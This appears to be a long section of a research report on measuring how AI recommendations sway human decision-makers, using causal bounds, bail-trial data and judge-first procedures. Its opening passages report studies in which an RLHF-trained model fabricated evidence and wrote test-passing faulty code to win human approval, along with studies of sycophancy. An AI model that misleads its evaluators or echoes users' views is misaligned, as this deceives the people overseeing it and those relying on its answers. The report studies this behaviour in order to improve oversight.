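Training may also make a model's answers more convincing to approvers without making them more accurate. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the first model to produce answers the second one scores highly. If raters can't spot a certain kind of error, an answer containing it can score as well as a correct one. A confident answer with invented evidence might even score better than one that admits uncertainty.

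In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a language model's programs and its answers to questions about long stories. People had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with the text available. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved its answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. In one story setup, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The trained model selected or fabricated evidence for its wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

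Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the scoring model never saw the stories. The trained model could rarely work out the right answer, and the scoring model had little basis for rewarding one, so the trained model could learn almost nothing except how to be persuasive.

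Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three setups with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the earlier fall in accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

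The 2024 experiment therefore still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to persuade a judge who can't check the facts, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. The evidence is wider for a related problem, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its user too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after training on human preferences, possibly because raters prefer answers that support their own views. An approver who tells a chatbot that a claim looks fraudulent and then asks for its opinion may therefore take its agreement as independent support when it is only repeating her view.

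### Reports about one's own reasons

An approver's own account of whether a recommendation influenced her may be unreliable. In the classic paper on this problem, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people name a cause that seems plausible, much as an outside observer would.

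In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson also found that participants' explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of people who had only read a description of the situation.

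In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) point out a weakness in the stockings study. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. If so, they were right to say they had judged the quality, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which they examined the pairs. An approver who denies that a recommendation influenced her could be right in the same limited way. She may have decided on the facts of the claim without realising that the recommendation determined which facts she considered.

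*Mental contamination and mental correction* (Wilson and Brekke, 1994) gives four conditions for removing an unwanted influence from a judgement. A person must be aware of the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust her judgement. If any of these is missing, she may correct too little, too much or not at all. For example, an approver who would have paid 4,000 dollars without advice might settle on 3,300 after seeing a recommendation of 2,500. If she correctly suspects that the advice lowered her figure, but thinks it did so by about 1,000 dollars instead of 700, she will overcorrect and pay 4,300.

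Judges often have to disregard information they have already heard, but it can still affect their decisions. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave more than 200 American judges hypothetical cases, and gave some of the judges additional information that they were legally required to ignore. On average, this information changed the judges' decisions when it was a demand made in settlement talks, a private conversation between a client and a lawyer, or an alleged rape victim's sexual history, even when the judges had themselves ruled it inadmissible.

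The judges succeeded in two situations. They disregarded a confession that the police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when deciding whether the police had had sufficient grounds for it. Well-developed legal rules govern both questions, and the judges may have been able to rely on those rules instead of their overall impression. If so, an approver might disregard a faulty recommendation more easily when the policy sets out exactly what to check than when she has to estimate the value of a damaged carpet. However, these experiments compared groups of judges, so they don't show that any particular judge disregarded the information.

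### Felt and actual influence

Most of this older research concerns influences that people had no reason to suspect, or information they were trying to ignore. An approver sees the AI recommendation on the screen and is supposed to consider it, so its influence should be easier to report. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people's reports can be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

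In the stocks experiment, Rahman and colleagues asked participants how much the AI had influenced them. The answers averaged 5.20 out of 7 after conversations with personalised arguments and 4.46 after the others. The group whose decisions had moved more also felt more influenced, but it did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. An office would therefore have found some sign of the effect by asking its approvers how much the system had influenced them, but not by asking how much they trusted it.

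Felt influence followed actual changes less closely in another comparison from the same experiment. Participants who initially disagreed more with the AI tended to move further toward it (a correlation of 0.40), but initial disagreement was not significantly correlated with felt influence (0.12). These figures suggest that people don't always notice a large change in their own judgement, but they don't test this directly, because participants who started further from the AI also had more room to move.

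Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the sources by how helpful they had been, and compared the rankings with each source's effect on the participant's intention to buy. In 67.4 per cent of cases, the source with the larger effect was also the one the participant ranked higher. In 27.8 per cent, participants ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had affected them more, and in 4.8 per cent they did the reverse. The 67.4 per cent is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because someone who always chose the reviews would have been right about as often. Participants also tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, which is better evidence, though the correlations were only about 0.2. The analysis was exploratory, and a person may know that something influenced her without considering it helpful.

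People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how persuasive an AI is. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI or another person, or did not discuss it at all. They rated the AI as more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. An approver who calls a recommendation convincing might therefore have made the same decision without it.

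People may not know how often they use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants expected to use it on 33 per cent of tasks but used it on 47 per cent. This finding concerns predictions about behaviour, not the causes of a judgement, so it is only indirect evidence on whether approvers are right when they deny that faulty advice influenced them.

### How much a denial is worth

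An approver's sincere denial that a recommendation influenced her is weak evidence, even if she is honest and has some insight into her own mind. If she has to explain a refusal, she can nearly always find a reason in the file, and that reason will seem like her own even if the recommendation led her to it. She would therefore deny any influence whether or not the advice had changed her decision. The same applies to a judge who says that a sentence would have been the same without a risk score.

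How weak it is depends on how often people deny an influence that was real. Suppose that recommendations changed 20 of 100 decisions, and that approvers deny any influence in 95 per cent of the other 80. The figures are again invented:

| Share of changed decisions in which the approver denies influence | Denials in total | Denials that are wrong | Chance that the advice changed a decision, given a denial |
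| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 per cent | 90 | 14 | 16 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 82 | 6 | 7 per cent |

In the first row, a denial lowers the chance that the advice changed the decision only slightly, from 20 to 16 per cent. An admission would raise it to 60 per cent, because approvers would admit influence in six of the changed decisions and four of the others.

None of these experiments measured such rates for professional decisions. Some evidence suggests that denials can be informative. In Pearson and colleagues' face experiment, participants who said they had ignored the guidance agreed with wrong suggestions about as often as people without guidance would be expected to. The people who denied being influenced were therefore mostly right as a group, but the comparison can't show which individual denials were true.

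Workplace denials may be less reliable than these. Online participants lose nothing by admitting that an AI influenced them, whereas an approver may fear looking careless, especially if the recommendation turned out to be wrong. Even a sincere approver has a harder question to answer than the Romanian residents, who had their earlier reading in front of them and could see whether they had changed it. If she sees the recommendation together with the file, she has no earlier answer to compare.

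## What can be inferred about one decision and about many

An approver's own account is weak evidence of whether advice influenced her, so an office has to compare decisions instead. In the notation Ben-Michael and colleagues use for the Dane County bail trial, D(1) is the decision she would make on a case if she saw the advice, and D(0) is the decision she would make on the same case if she didn't. The advice changed her decision if these two potential decisions differ. She only ever makes one of them, because she either sees the advice on a case or doesn't.

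### Asking the same approver again

The office could hand her the file a second time without the recommendation. If it does so the next day, she will probably remember the recommendation and her decision. If it waits a month, she may have forgotten them, but she will also have handled several hundred other claims and may read more or less carefully than she did the first time.

She may also decide differently on a second look. Suppose she reads 100 files twice, without advice either time, and reaches a different decision on 12 of them. If she had seen recommendations at one of the readings and ignored them, the office would still have found about 12 differences. It could allow for this by having some approvers read every file twice without advice. If they change 12 decisions in 100, and approvers who see advice at one of the two readings change 20, the advice probably had some effect, but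 the office still couldn't tell which of the 20 decisions changed because of it.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, a mathematical treatment of when one event caused another, Tian and Pearl (2013) caution that using what happened to a person at one time to infer how she would respond at another assumes that whatever governs her response has stayed the same. They find this reasonable for a patient's genes but less so in economics, where conditions change constantly. An approver's memory and attention probably change faster than her genes. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020), an economics paper on job loss, finds that repeated observations of the same people can greatly narrow the possible answers, but again only with added assumptions.

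### What randomly withholding advice shows

An office can't observe how an approver would decide the same claim both with and without an AI recommendation, but it can estimate how often each kind of decision is wrong. The AI system produces a recommendation for every claim, and the office shows the approver the recommendations for a randomly chosen half. After establishing the right answers, the office selects the claims on which the recommendation was wrong. Chance alone determined whether the approver saw the faulty advice on these claims, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the share of claims decided wrongly in the group where she saw the advice, and p<sub>0</sub> the share in the group where she did not. The difference, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>, is the average effect of faulty advice on errors.

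The comparison works only if advice on one file doesn't affect decisions on others. An approver who has just read a recommendation to refuse a hail claim may reason the same way on the next hail claim, even though the office withheld the advice on that one. The office would then underestimate the advice's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues limit their analysis to first arrests partly to reduce this problem.

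Even a perfect trial of this kind gives only the two error rates. To see what is missing, let w be the share of files that the approver would get wrong either way. Then:

share made worse by the advice = p<sub>1</sub> − w

share made better by the advice = p<sub>0</sub> − w

The trial doesn't reveal w, but it limits it. The share wrong either way can't be larger than p<sub>1</sub> or p<sub>0</sub>, and it can't be so small that the different outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent of files. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of w into these equations gives:

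max(0, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) ≤ share made worse ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub>, 1 − p<sub>0</sub>)

|p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>| ≤ share changed in either direction ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>0</sub>, 2 − p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)

Tian and Pearl give the range for the share of decisions made worse and show that narrowing it requires more data or assumptions. The range for changes in either direction follows from the same reasoning. This reasoning assumes that the approver has only two options, such as paying or refusing. If she also sets the amount, faulty advice can move her from one wrong amount to another, and counting right and wrong decisions would not reveal that change.

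Suppose approvers get 40 per cent of files wrong when they see faulty advice and 15 per cent wrong when they don't. Each row below fits those results:

| Per 100 files | Wrong either way | Wrong only with the advice | Wrong only without it | Right either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest changes | 15 | 25 | 0 | 60 |
| Errors with and without advice unrelated | 6 | 34 | 9 | 51 |
| Most changes | 0 | 40 | 15 | 45 |

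So the faulty advice made between 25 and 40 per cent of the decisions worse and left between 45 and 75 per cent unaffected. More files would not narrow the range from 25 to 40, because it comes from never seeing both decisions on the same file. They would only make the estimate of the 25-point difference more precise. Its margin of error is about four points either way with 1,000 files in each half, and less than half a point with 100,000.

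A randomised trial can leave a very wide range for the number of wrong decisions caused by an AI. In Lehner and Yeo's invented radiology figures, 80 of 1,000 patients received a wrong decision only because of the AI. A trial on such patients would have shown about 200 errors per 1,000 with the AI and 235 without it. Those results are consistent with the AI having caused anywhere from 0 to 200 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients.

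### No average effect

Suppose the error rate is 20 per cent both with and without faulty advice. The advice may have changed no decisions, or it may have turned 20 correct decisions in every 100 into errors and 20 errors into correct decisions, changing 40 per cent of all decisions.

Faulty advice can accidentally lead to a correct decision. Suppose an AI recommends refusing a claim because no storm reached the address. The approver finds this odd, checks the weather records and sees that there was a storm. Without the advice, she would not have checked, and she would have refused the claim because the damage looked like wear and tear. If such corrections offset the errors that faulty advice causes, an office can correctly report no effect on its error rate, but that might not reassure the claimants whose decisions changed.

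Some of the apparent change may be due to chance. An approver may have no fixed answer that she would have given without the advice, only a tendency to decide one way or the other. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, find that the ranges above stay the same if outcomes are partly random even after every cause is known. But an approver who has a 20 per cent chance of error on every file, with or without the advice, would be wrong only with it on 16 files in 100 (0.2 × 0.8) and wrong only without it on another 16. Her decisions would differ on 32 files, although the advice had no effect.

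If approvers decide partly by chance, some decisions will differ from the ones they would have made without advice, even when the advice had no influence. Defining an unaffected decision as one that matches the decision without advice would wrongly count these as affected. An office that wants to know about influence would do better to ask whether the advice changed the approver's chance of error.

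### The chance that advice caused an error

A claimant who has received a wrong refusal is interested in the wrong decisions only. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. For faulty advice, it is the share of decisions made worse divided by the share that were wrong with the advice:

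(share made worse) / p<sub>1</sub>

If the error rate is 40 per cent with faulty advice and 15 per cent without it, the advice was responsible for between 62.5 per cent (25/40) and 100 per cent of the wrong decisions made with it.

The lower figure equals 1 − p<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>, which is above one half whenever faulty advice more than doubles the error rate. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubling of risk before holding someone responsible for a harm, and they call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". It is conservative because a smaller increase doesn't show that the harm probably had another cause. If faulty advice raises the error rate from 20 to 25 per cent, it may still cause anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent of the errors.

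Records of what people chose for themselves can sometimes narrow the answer. Tian and Pearl give an invented example of a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 1.6 per cent of patients who received the drug died, compared with 1.4 per cent of those who didn't. The trial alone shows only that the drug caused at least 12.5 per cent of the deaths among patients who took it. Outside the trial, half of patients chose the drug. Of these, 0.2 per cent died, compared with 2.8 per cent of those who declined it.

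The patients who declined the drug are half of the population, so their deaths amount to 1.4 per cent of all patients. The death rate when nobody takes the drug is also 1.4 per cent. Therefore, none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, which means the drug caused every death among them.

An office could combine its log with a trial in the same way if its approvers choose when to open the AI's advice, but an office that displays the advice on every file has no log of such choices. Even with a log, the answer is seldom exact. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves that combining the two kinds of data gives an exact figure above zero for the share of people harmed only if either harm or benefit is impossible within each of two groups, those who would choose the treatment and those who would decline it.

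### Assuming that faulty advice never helps

A researcher can get a single figure by assuming that faulty advice never turns a wrong decision into a right one. The approver then gets every file wrong with the advice that she gets wrong without it. In the example, this makes w equal to 15 per cent, so the share made worse is exactly 40 − 15 = 25 per cent, and the advice caused 25 ÷ 40 = 62.5 per cent of the wrong decisions. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention".

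Data on single cases can't confirm the assumption, though it seems plausible for faulty advice. A counterexample would be a file that the approver gets wrong without the advice and right with it. To identify one, the office would have to see both decisions. All three rows of the earlier table are consistent with the same trial results, but only the top row satisfies the assumption.

Data can contradict it, though. Suppose the 40 and 15 per cent are averages over two equally common kinds of claim:

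| Kind of claim | Wrong with faulty advice | Wrong without advice | Made worse by the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm damage | 10% | 20% | 0–10% |
| Burst pipes | 70% | 10% | 60–70% |
| Both together | 40% | 15% | 30–40% |

Approvers made fewer errors on storm claims when they saw the faulty advice, so the advice must have helped with some of those claims. The assumption is therefore false, and the 25 per cent figure based on it for all claims is too low. The true share is at least 30 per cent.

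*What's the Harm?* (2022) gives the general form of this method, which is to calculate the range for each kind of case and then average the ranges. The result is never wider than the range for all cases together and is sometimes much narrower. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) proves that splitting the cases into two groups is enough to reach the best possible lower or upper limit. An office would still have to find the right split, which it may not know in advance.

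Grouping matters even more for a single claimant. If the approver wrongly refused a burst-pipe claim after faulty advice, the chance that the advice caused the error is at least 60/70, or 86 per cent. For a storm claim, it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Someone who doesn't know the type of claim would say at least 75 per cent (30/40). Each answer is correct given what the person knows, so none is a fixed property of the decision.

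Watson and Beckers add another objection to monotonicity. If approvers decide partly by chance, monotonicity requires that on every file an approver is either certain to err with the advice or certain to decide correctly without it. Few real decisions are that certain. They propose a milder assumption, that faulty advice does not lower the chance of error on any file. Applied to error rates of 40 and 15 per cent, their formula puts the share made worse between 25 and 37 per cent. This range is easier to defend than an exact 25 per cent, but it is barely narrower than the original one.

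### The Dane County bail trial

In the Dane County trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge saw the advice in a random half of bail hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prosecutor and the defence lawyer saw it in the same hearings, so any difference between the halves includes the effect of the advice on what the lawyers argued.

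Ben-Michael and colleagues report these counts for 1,891 first arrests, sorted by the recommendation whether or not the judge saw it. The bottom row is arithmetic from the counts:

| | Advice withheld, release recommended | Advice withheld, cash recommended | Advice shown, release recommended | Advice shown, cash recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released on a signature | 510 | 195 | 543 | 162 |
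| Cash bail | 89 | 149 | 70 | 173 |
| Share given cash bail | 14.9% | 43.3% | 11.4% | 51.6% |

The judge required cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases without the advice (238 of 943) and 25.6 per cent with it (243 of 948). With the advice, cash bail was less common where the recommendation was release and more common where it was cash. These changes cancelled out in the totals, so comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that the advice made no difference. Both changes brought decisions closer to the recommendations, and agreement rose by 5.6 points.

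Some of these differences could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the counts gives the 8.3-point rise in cash bail a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points. The interval for the 3.4-point fall where the advice was release runs from a fall of 7 points to a slight rise, so that result is weak evidence on its own. The rise in agreement is calculated from all the cases, and its interval is about 2 to 10 points. The trial therefore gives better evidence that the advice moved decisions towards its recommendations overall than that it did so for either recommendation separately.

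The formula for changes in either direction also applies here, with rates of cash bail in place of error rates. The totals alone show only that the advice changed between 0.4 and 51 per cent of decisions. Splitting the cases by recommendation raises the lower figure to about 5 per cent and leaves the upper one unchanged. If the advice never caused the judge to decide against its recommendation, it changed about 5 per cent of decisions, before allowing for sampling error. The trial doesn't show whether that condition holds. A judge who distrusts the scores might sometimes do the opposite of what they suggest.

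It is harder to find out whether the decisions got better. A judge errs by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. Nobody can observe whether a person who had to pay would have behaved without paying. But the two halves were formed at random, so about the same share of each would have behaved if released on a signature. If the judge released fewer of these people in one half, the judge must have demanded cash from correspondingly more of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the halves, but not either rate itself.

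There was no significant difference for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. Separating the cases by recommendation gave similar results, so the judge did not detectably improve at knowing when to override the advice. The figures come from interim data and are presented as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final results.

Griffin and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from the full trial. Among people with the second-highest score for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent were released on a signature when the advice was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Yet 28 per cent of all cases with the advice and 27 per cent without it involved a new crime, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their best guesses are that the scores predicted behaviour poorly and that bail rarely deterred anyone.

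Griffin and colleagues also say that the scores caused no harm, but equal averages don't show this. The averages would be equal if the scores affected nobody, but also if they led to some crimes and prevented as many others. They have a separate reason to think such effects were small, an estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrested people. If that is right, the scores can have changed whether someone offended in at most about one case in twenty. This limit doesn't count the harm to people who had to find several hundred dollars, or stay in jail, because of a score.

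The comparison ended with the trial. Dane County began printing the scores for every eligible defendant in custody in January 2020, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). Records of hearings in which everyone sees the scores can't show whether the scores' influence has changed since then.

### Counterfactual harm

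So far, a decision has counted as simply right or wrong. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm more generally, so that large losses count for more than small ones. They compare how well off a person is after an action with how well off she would have been after a chosen default action:

harm = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is a possible outcome of the default action (showing no advice), and U is the value of an outcome to the person affected. The sum is over every possible y\*.

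Suppose an approver who saw a faulty recommendation paid a claimant 3,300 dollars. The office believes there is a 70 per cent chance that she would have paid 4,000 without the advice and a 30 per cent chance that she would have paid 3,000. The expected harm to the claimant is 0.7 × 700 + 0.3 × 0 = 490 dollars. The second term is zero because the max in the formula prevents a possible gain from offsetting a possible loss. The gain counts separately, as an expected benefit of 0.3 × 300 = 90 dollars. The expected change in what the claimant received is the benefit minus the harm, a loss of 400 dollars.

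The probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent can't come from data alone, because they connect what happened with what would have happened instead. Richens and colleagues assume that a causal model supplies them. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average harm is the share of decisions made worse. The ranges given earlier apply to that share without a causal model.

Richens and colleagues argue that averages hide a morally important difference between treatments. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others. A second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. But 10 per cent of all patients given the second treatment die from it when they would have survived untreated, while the first causes no such deaths. Richens and colleagues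 think doctors would prefer the treatment that harms nobody.

Watson and Beckers describe a dispute in medicine over whether the chance of harm should guide decisions. Mueller and Pearl want doctors to weigh it separately, while Dawid and Senn would treat whenever the average effect is positive. One of Dawid and Senn's objections is that doctors can seldom know the chance of harm. Watson and Beckers reply that a doctor doesn't need an exact figure if the highest possible value is low enough.

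Their reply can help an office decide whether to keep an AI system. Suppose the system cuts errors from 20 to 12 per cent, counting right and wrong recommendations together. At worst, out of every 100 decisions, it spoiled 12 that would have been right and rescued 20 that would have been wrong. If the office considers a spoiled decision 1.5 times as bad as a rescued one is good, it should keep the system even in that case, since 12 × 1.5 = 18 is less than 20. If it considers a spoiled decision three times as bad, the trial can't settle the question. The office could then look for a form of advice that does less harm, such as a restricted set of options with a limit on how often the restriction makes decisions worse.

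### What each kind of data supports

| What the office has | What it can say about one decision | What it can say about many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A log of recommendations and decisions | Whether the approver followed the advice | How often approvers follow it |
| Two readings by the same approver, with and without the advice | Whether the readings differ, but not why | How many changes exceed those between two readings without advice |
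| Advice withheld at random, with the right answers known | A range for the chance that faulty advice caused an error, if the case is typical of its group | The average effect on errors, and a range for the share of decisions changed |
| The same trial, assuming that faulty advice never helps | One figure for that chance | One figure for the share made worse |

People who have not seen the advice can also review past decisions. If they reverse more of the decisions made after faulty advice than of those made after no advice, that is again a difference between groups of decisions.

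A trial can nearly settle whether advice affected a single decision if approvers almost always decide such cases the same way. If they never make mistakes on a certain kind of claim without advice, then faulty advice caused any mistake they make on such a claim after seeing it. Or suppose approvers refused all 300 claims on lapsed policies when they saw the advice and all 300 when they didn't. The true rate of exceptions is then probably below 1 per cent in each group, so the advice probably changed at most about 2 per cent of these decisions. An office could say with some confidence that the advice did not change the outcome of a particular refusal, though it may have changed the reason given in the letter. Few disputed claims are likely to be this clear-cut.

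## Recording the approver's judgement before the advice is shown

An office that shows advice with every file never learns what its approvers would have decided alone. It can recover some of that information by asking each approver for an answer before she sees the recommendation. In the claims office, the procedure would have five steps:

1. The approver opens a file that contains the claim form, the policy and the weather records, but no recommendation, fraud score or other AI output.
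2. She records whether to pay, how much, and why. The software stamps the entry with the time and locks it.
3. The software shows her the recommendation, which the AI system has produced without seeing her answer.
4. She makes the final decision with the file still open.
5. If her decision or her reasons have changed, she explains the change.

The core of this procedure is the judge-advisor system, a standard design in research on advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes its three stages as a first prediction, the advice and a final decision. Recording the reasons as well lets an office catch a case like the lapsed policy, where the approver refuses both times but replaces a true reason with the AI's false one.

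Approvers usually see the advice before recording a judgement, which leaves much less evidence of how it affected them. RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, shows officials its rating first, and they then confirm or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials depart from the rating only 3.2 per cent of the time. This measures how often they agree with the rating, but not how much they rely on it.

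Radiology and forensic science have long separated judgements in similar ways. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Where the readings are independent, neither sees the other's opinion, and if they disagree, they discuss the case or a third radiologist decides. In a forensic procedure called sequential unmasking, a DNA analyst records her interpretation of the crime-scene sample before she sees the suspect's profile. The sample may be degraded or contain several people's DNA, and if she saw the profile first, she might read an ambiguous trace as a match because she was looking for one.

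The five steps above resemble sequential unmasking because the same person judges before and after receiving the extra information. Double reading uses a second person instead, and researchers have proposed a version in which an AI system is one of the readers.

### What the two answers reveal

When the first judgement and the advice conflict and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, take them from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

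| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Over-reliance here covers only people who gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation, whereas elsewhere in this report it covers everyone who accepted a wrong recommendation.

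An office can turn these counts into two rates. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgements that the approver keeps when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that she corrects when the advice is right. Suppose an approver's first judgement conflicts with the advice on 100 claims. She was right on 30 of them and keeps her answer on 24, a self-reliance rate of 80 per cent. The AI was right on the other 70, and she adopts its answer on 28, an AI reliance rate of 40 per cent. She makes 48 errors in total, compared with 70 if she had ignored the advice and 30 if she had always followed it.

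Both rates are necessary, because an approver can resist wrong advice by resisting all advice. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose a cold, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms, with help from two AI tools. The researchers trained one tool on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, then chose test cases so that each tool was wrong half of the time. With the balanced tool, participants kept an average of 58 per cent of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and corrected 55 per cent of their wrong answers when it was right. With the skewed tool, they kept 75 per cent but corrected only 12 per cent. The first rate alone would suggest that they did better with the skewed tool.

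When the first judgement and the advice agree, the case doesn't show whether the approver relied on the advice, so von Felten and colleagues assign it no outcome. This leaves out the harm wrong advice can do when it keeps an approver from checking further. Suppose an approver enters "refuse" with some doubt and intends to ask for the plumber's report. The AI system also recommends refusal, so she doesn't ask. Her final answer matches her first, but she might have found her mistake if she hadn't seen the advice.

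Cases where the approver's first answer conflicts with the AI's are easier to interpret, though still somewhat ambiguous. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) treats adopting the AI's answer as a direct measure of reliance in 206 trials where the two answers differed. But people also change their minds when they look at a case again. If the only options are paying and refusing, every change of mind after a conflict matches the AI's answer, whatever caused it.

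### Experiments that vary the order

Agudo and colleagues tested whether making a judgement before seeing advice protects people from wrong advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to read three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

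One group judged each case, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The other group saw the rating first, then judged the case once the rating was off the screen. In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2 per cent of the people who had not yet seen it judged correctly, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had.

The first group then saw the wrong rating, and only 43.2 per cent of its members gave the right final answer, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group. Most of the first group's advantage had therefore gone, and chance could easily produce the difference that remained. No group gave a second answer without advice, so being asked twice may explain part of the first group's fall, but 23 points seems too large for that to be the main cause.

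Few of these people adopted the AI's rating outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up with the AI's answer and 32 with the right one, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". A log of accepted and rejected recommendations would have recorded those who chose "medium" as overruling the AI.

A second experiment, with 260 people, used nine cases with clearer evidence, and the advice was wrong in three of them. Again, people's first judgements were better when they had not seen the wrong advice. Where the statements pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the advice put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, against 28 for those who had. After both groups had seen the advice, 31.3 per cent of those who judged first were right on all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others.

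Professionals in another experiment held on to their first judgements much more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after entering provisional answers. Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI's.

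When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who had seen its output from the start reported the finding 71 per cent of the time, and the others 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least:

| | AI shown from the start | Provisional answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

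These differences are small and come from only 19 people, but they are in the expected direction. Radiologists who gave a provisional answer were less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (91 and 90 per cent). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so giving a provisional answer took no noticeable extra time.

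Expertise may explain why the radiologists kept their answers and Agudo's participants often did not, but the screen design may also have contributed. The radiologists' own answers stayed in place unless they changed them, whereas Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating. An approver who has to start from the AI's answer may treat it as the default even if she has already given her own. Neither experiment varied the screen, so this is a guess, but an office could avoid the problem by having approvers enter the final decision from scratch.

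Other experiments on the order of judgement and advice found effects of different sizes. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice did better when it was wrong, though they still followed some of its errors. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which making a prediction first improved accuracy only slightly, and an earlier study of their own that found no difference. In the experiment on product reviews, Wang and colleagues found that people often made no revision when they saw the AI summary after the reviews.

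If the advice is usually good, seeing it late can be a disadvantage. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for joint diagnosis. Doctors who could use it from the outset scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had it from the outset scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI working alone had the highest average score, so these doctors risked little by deferring to it.

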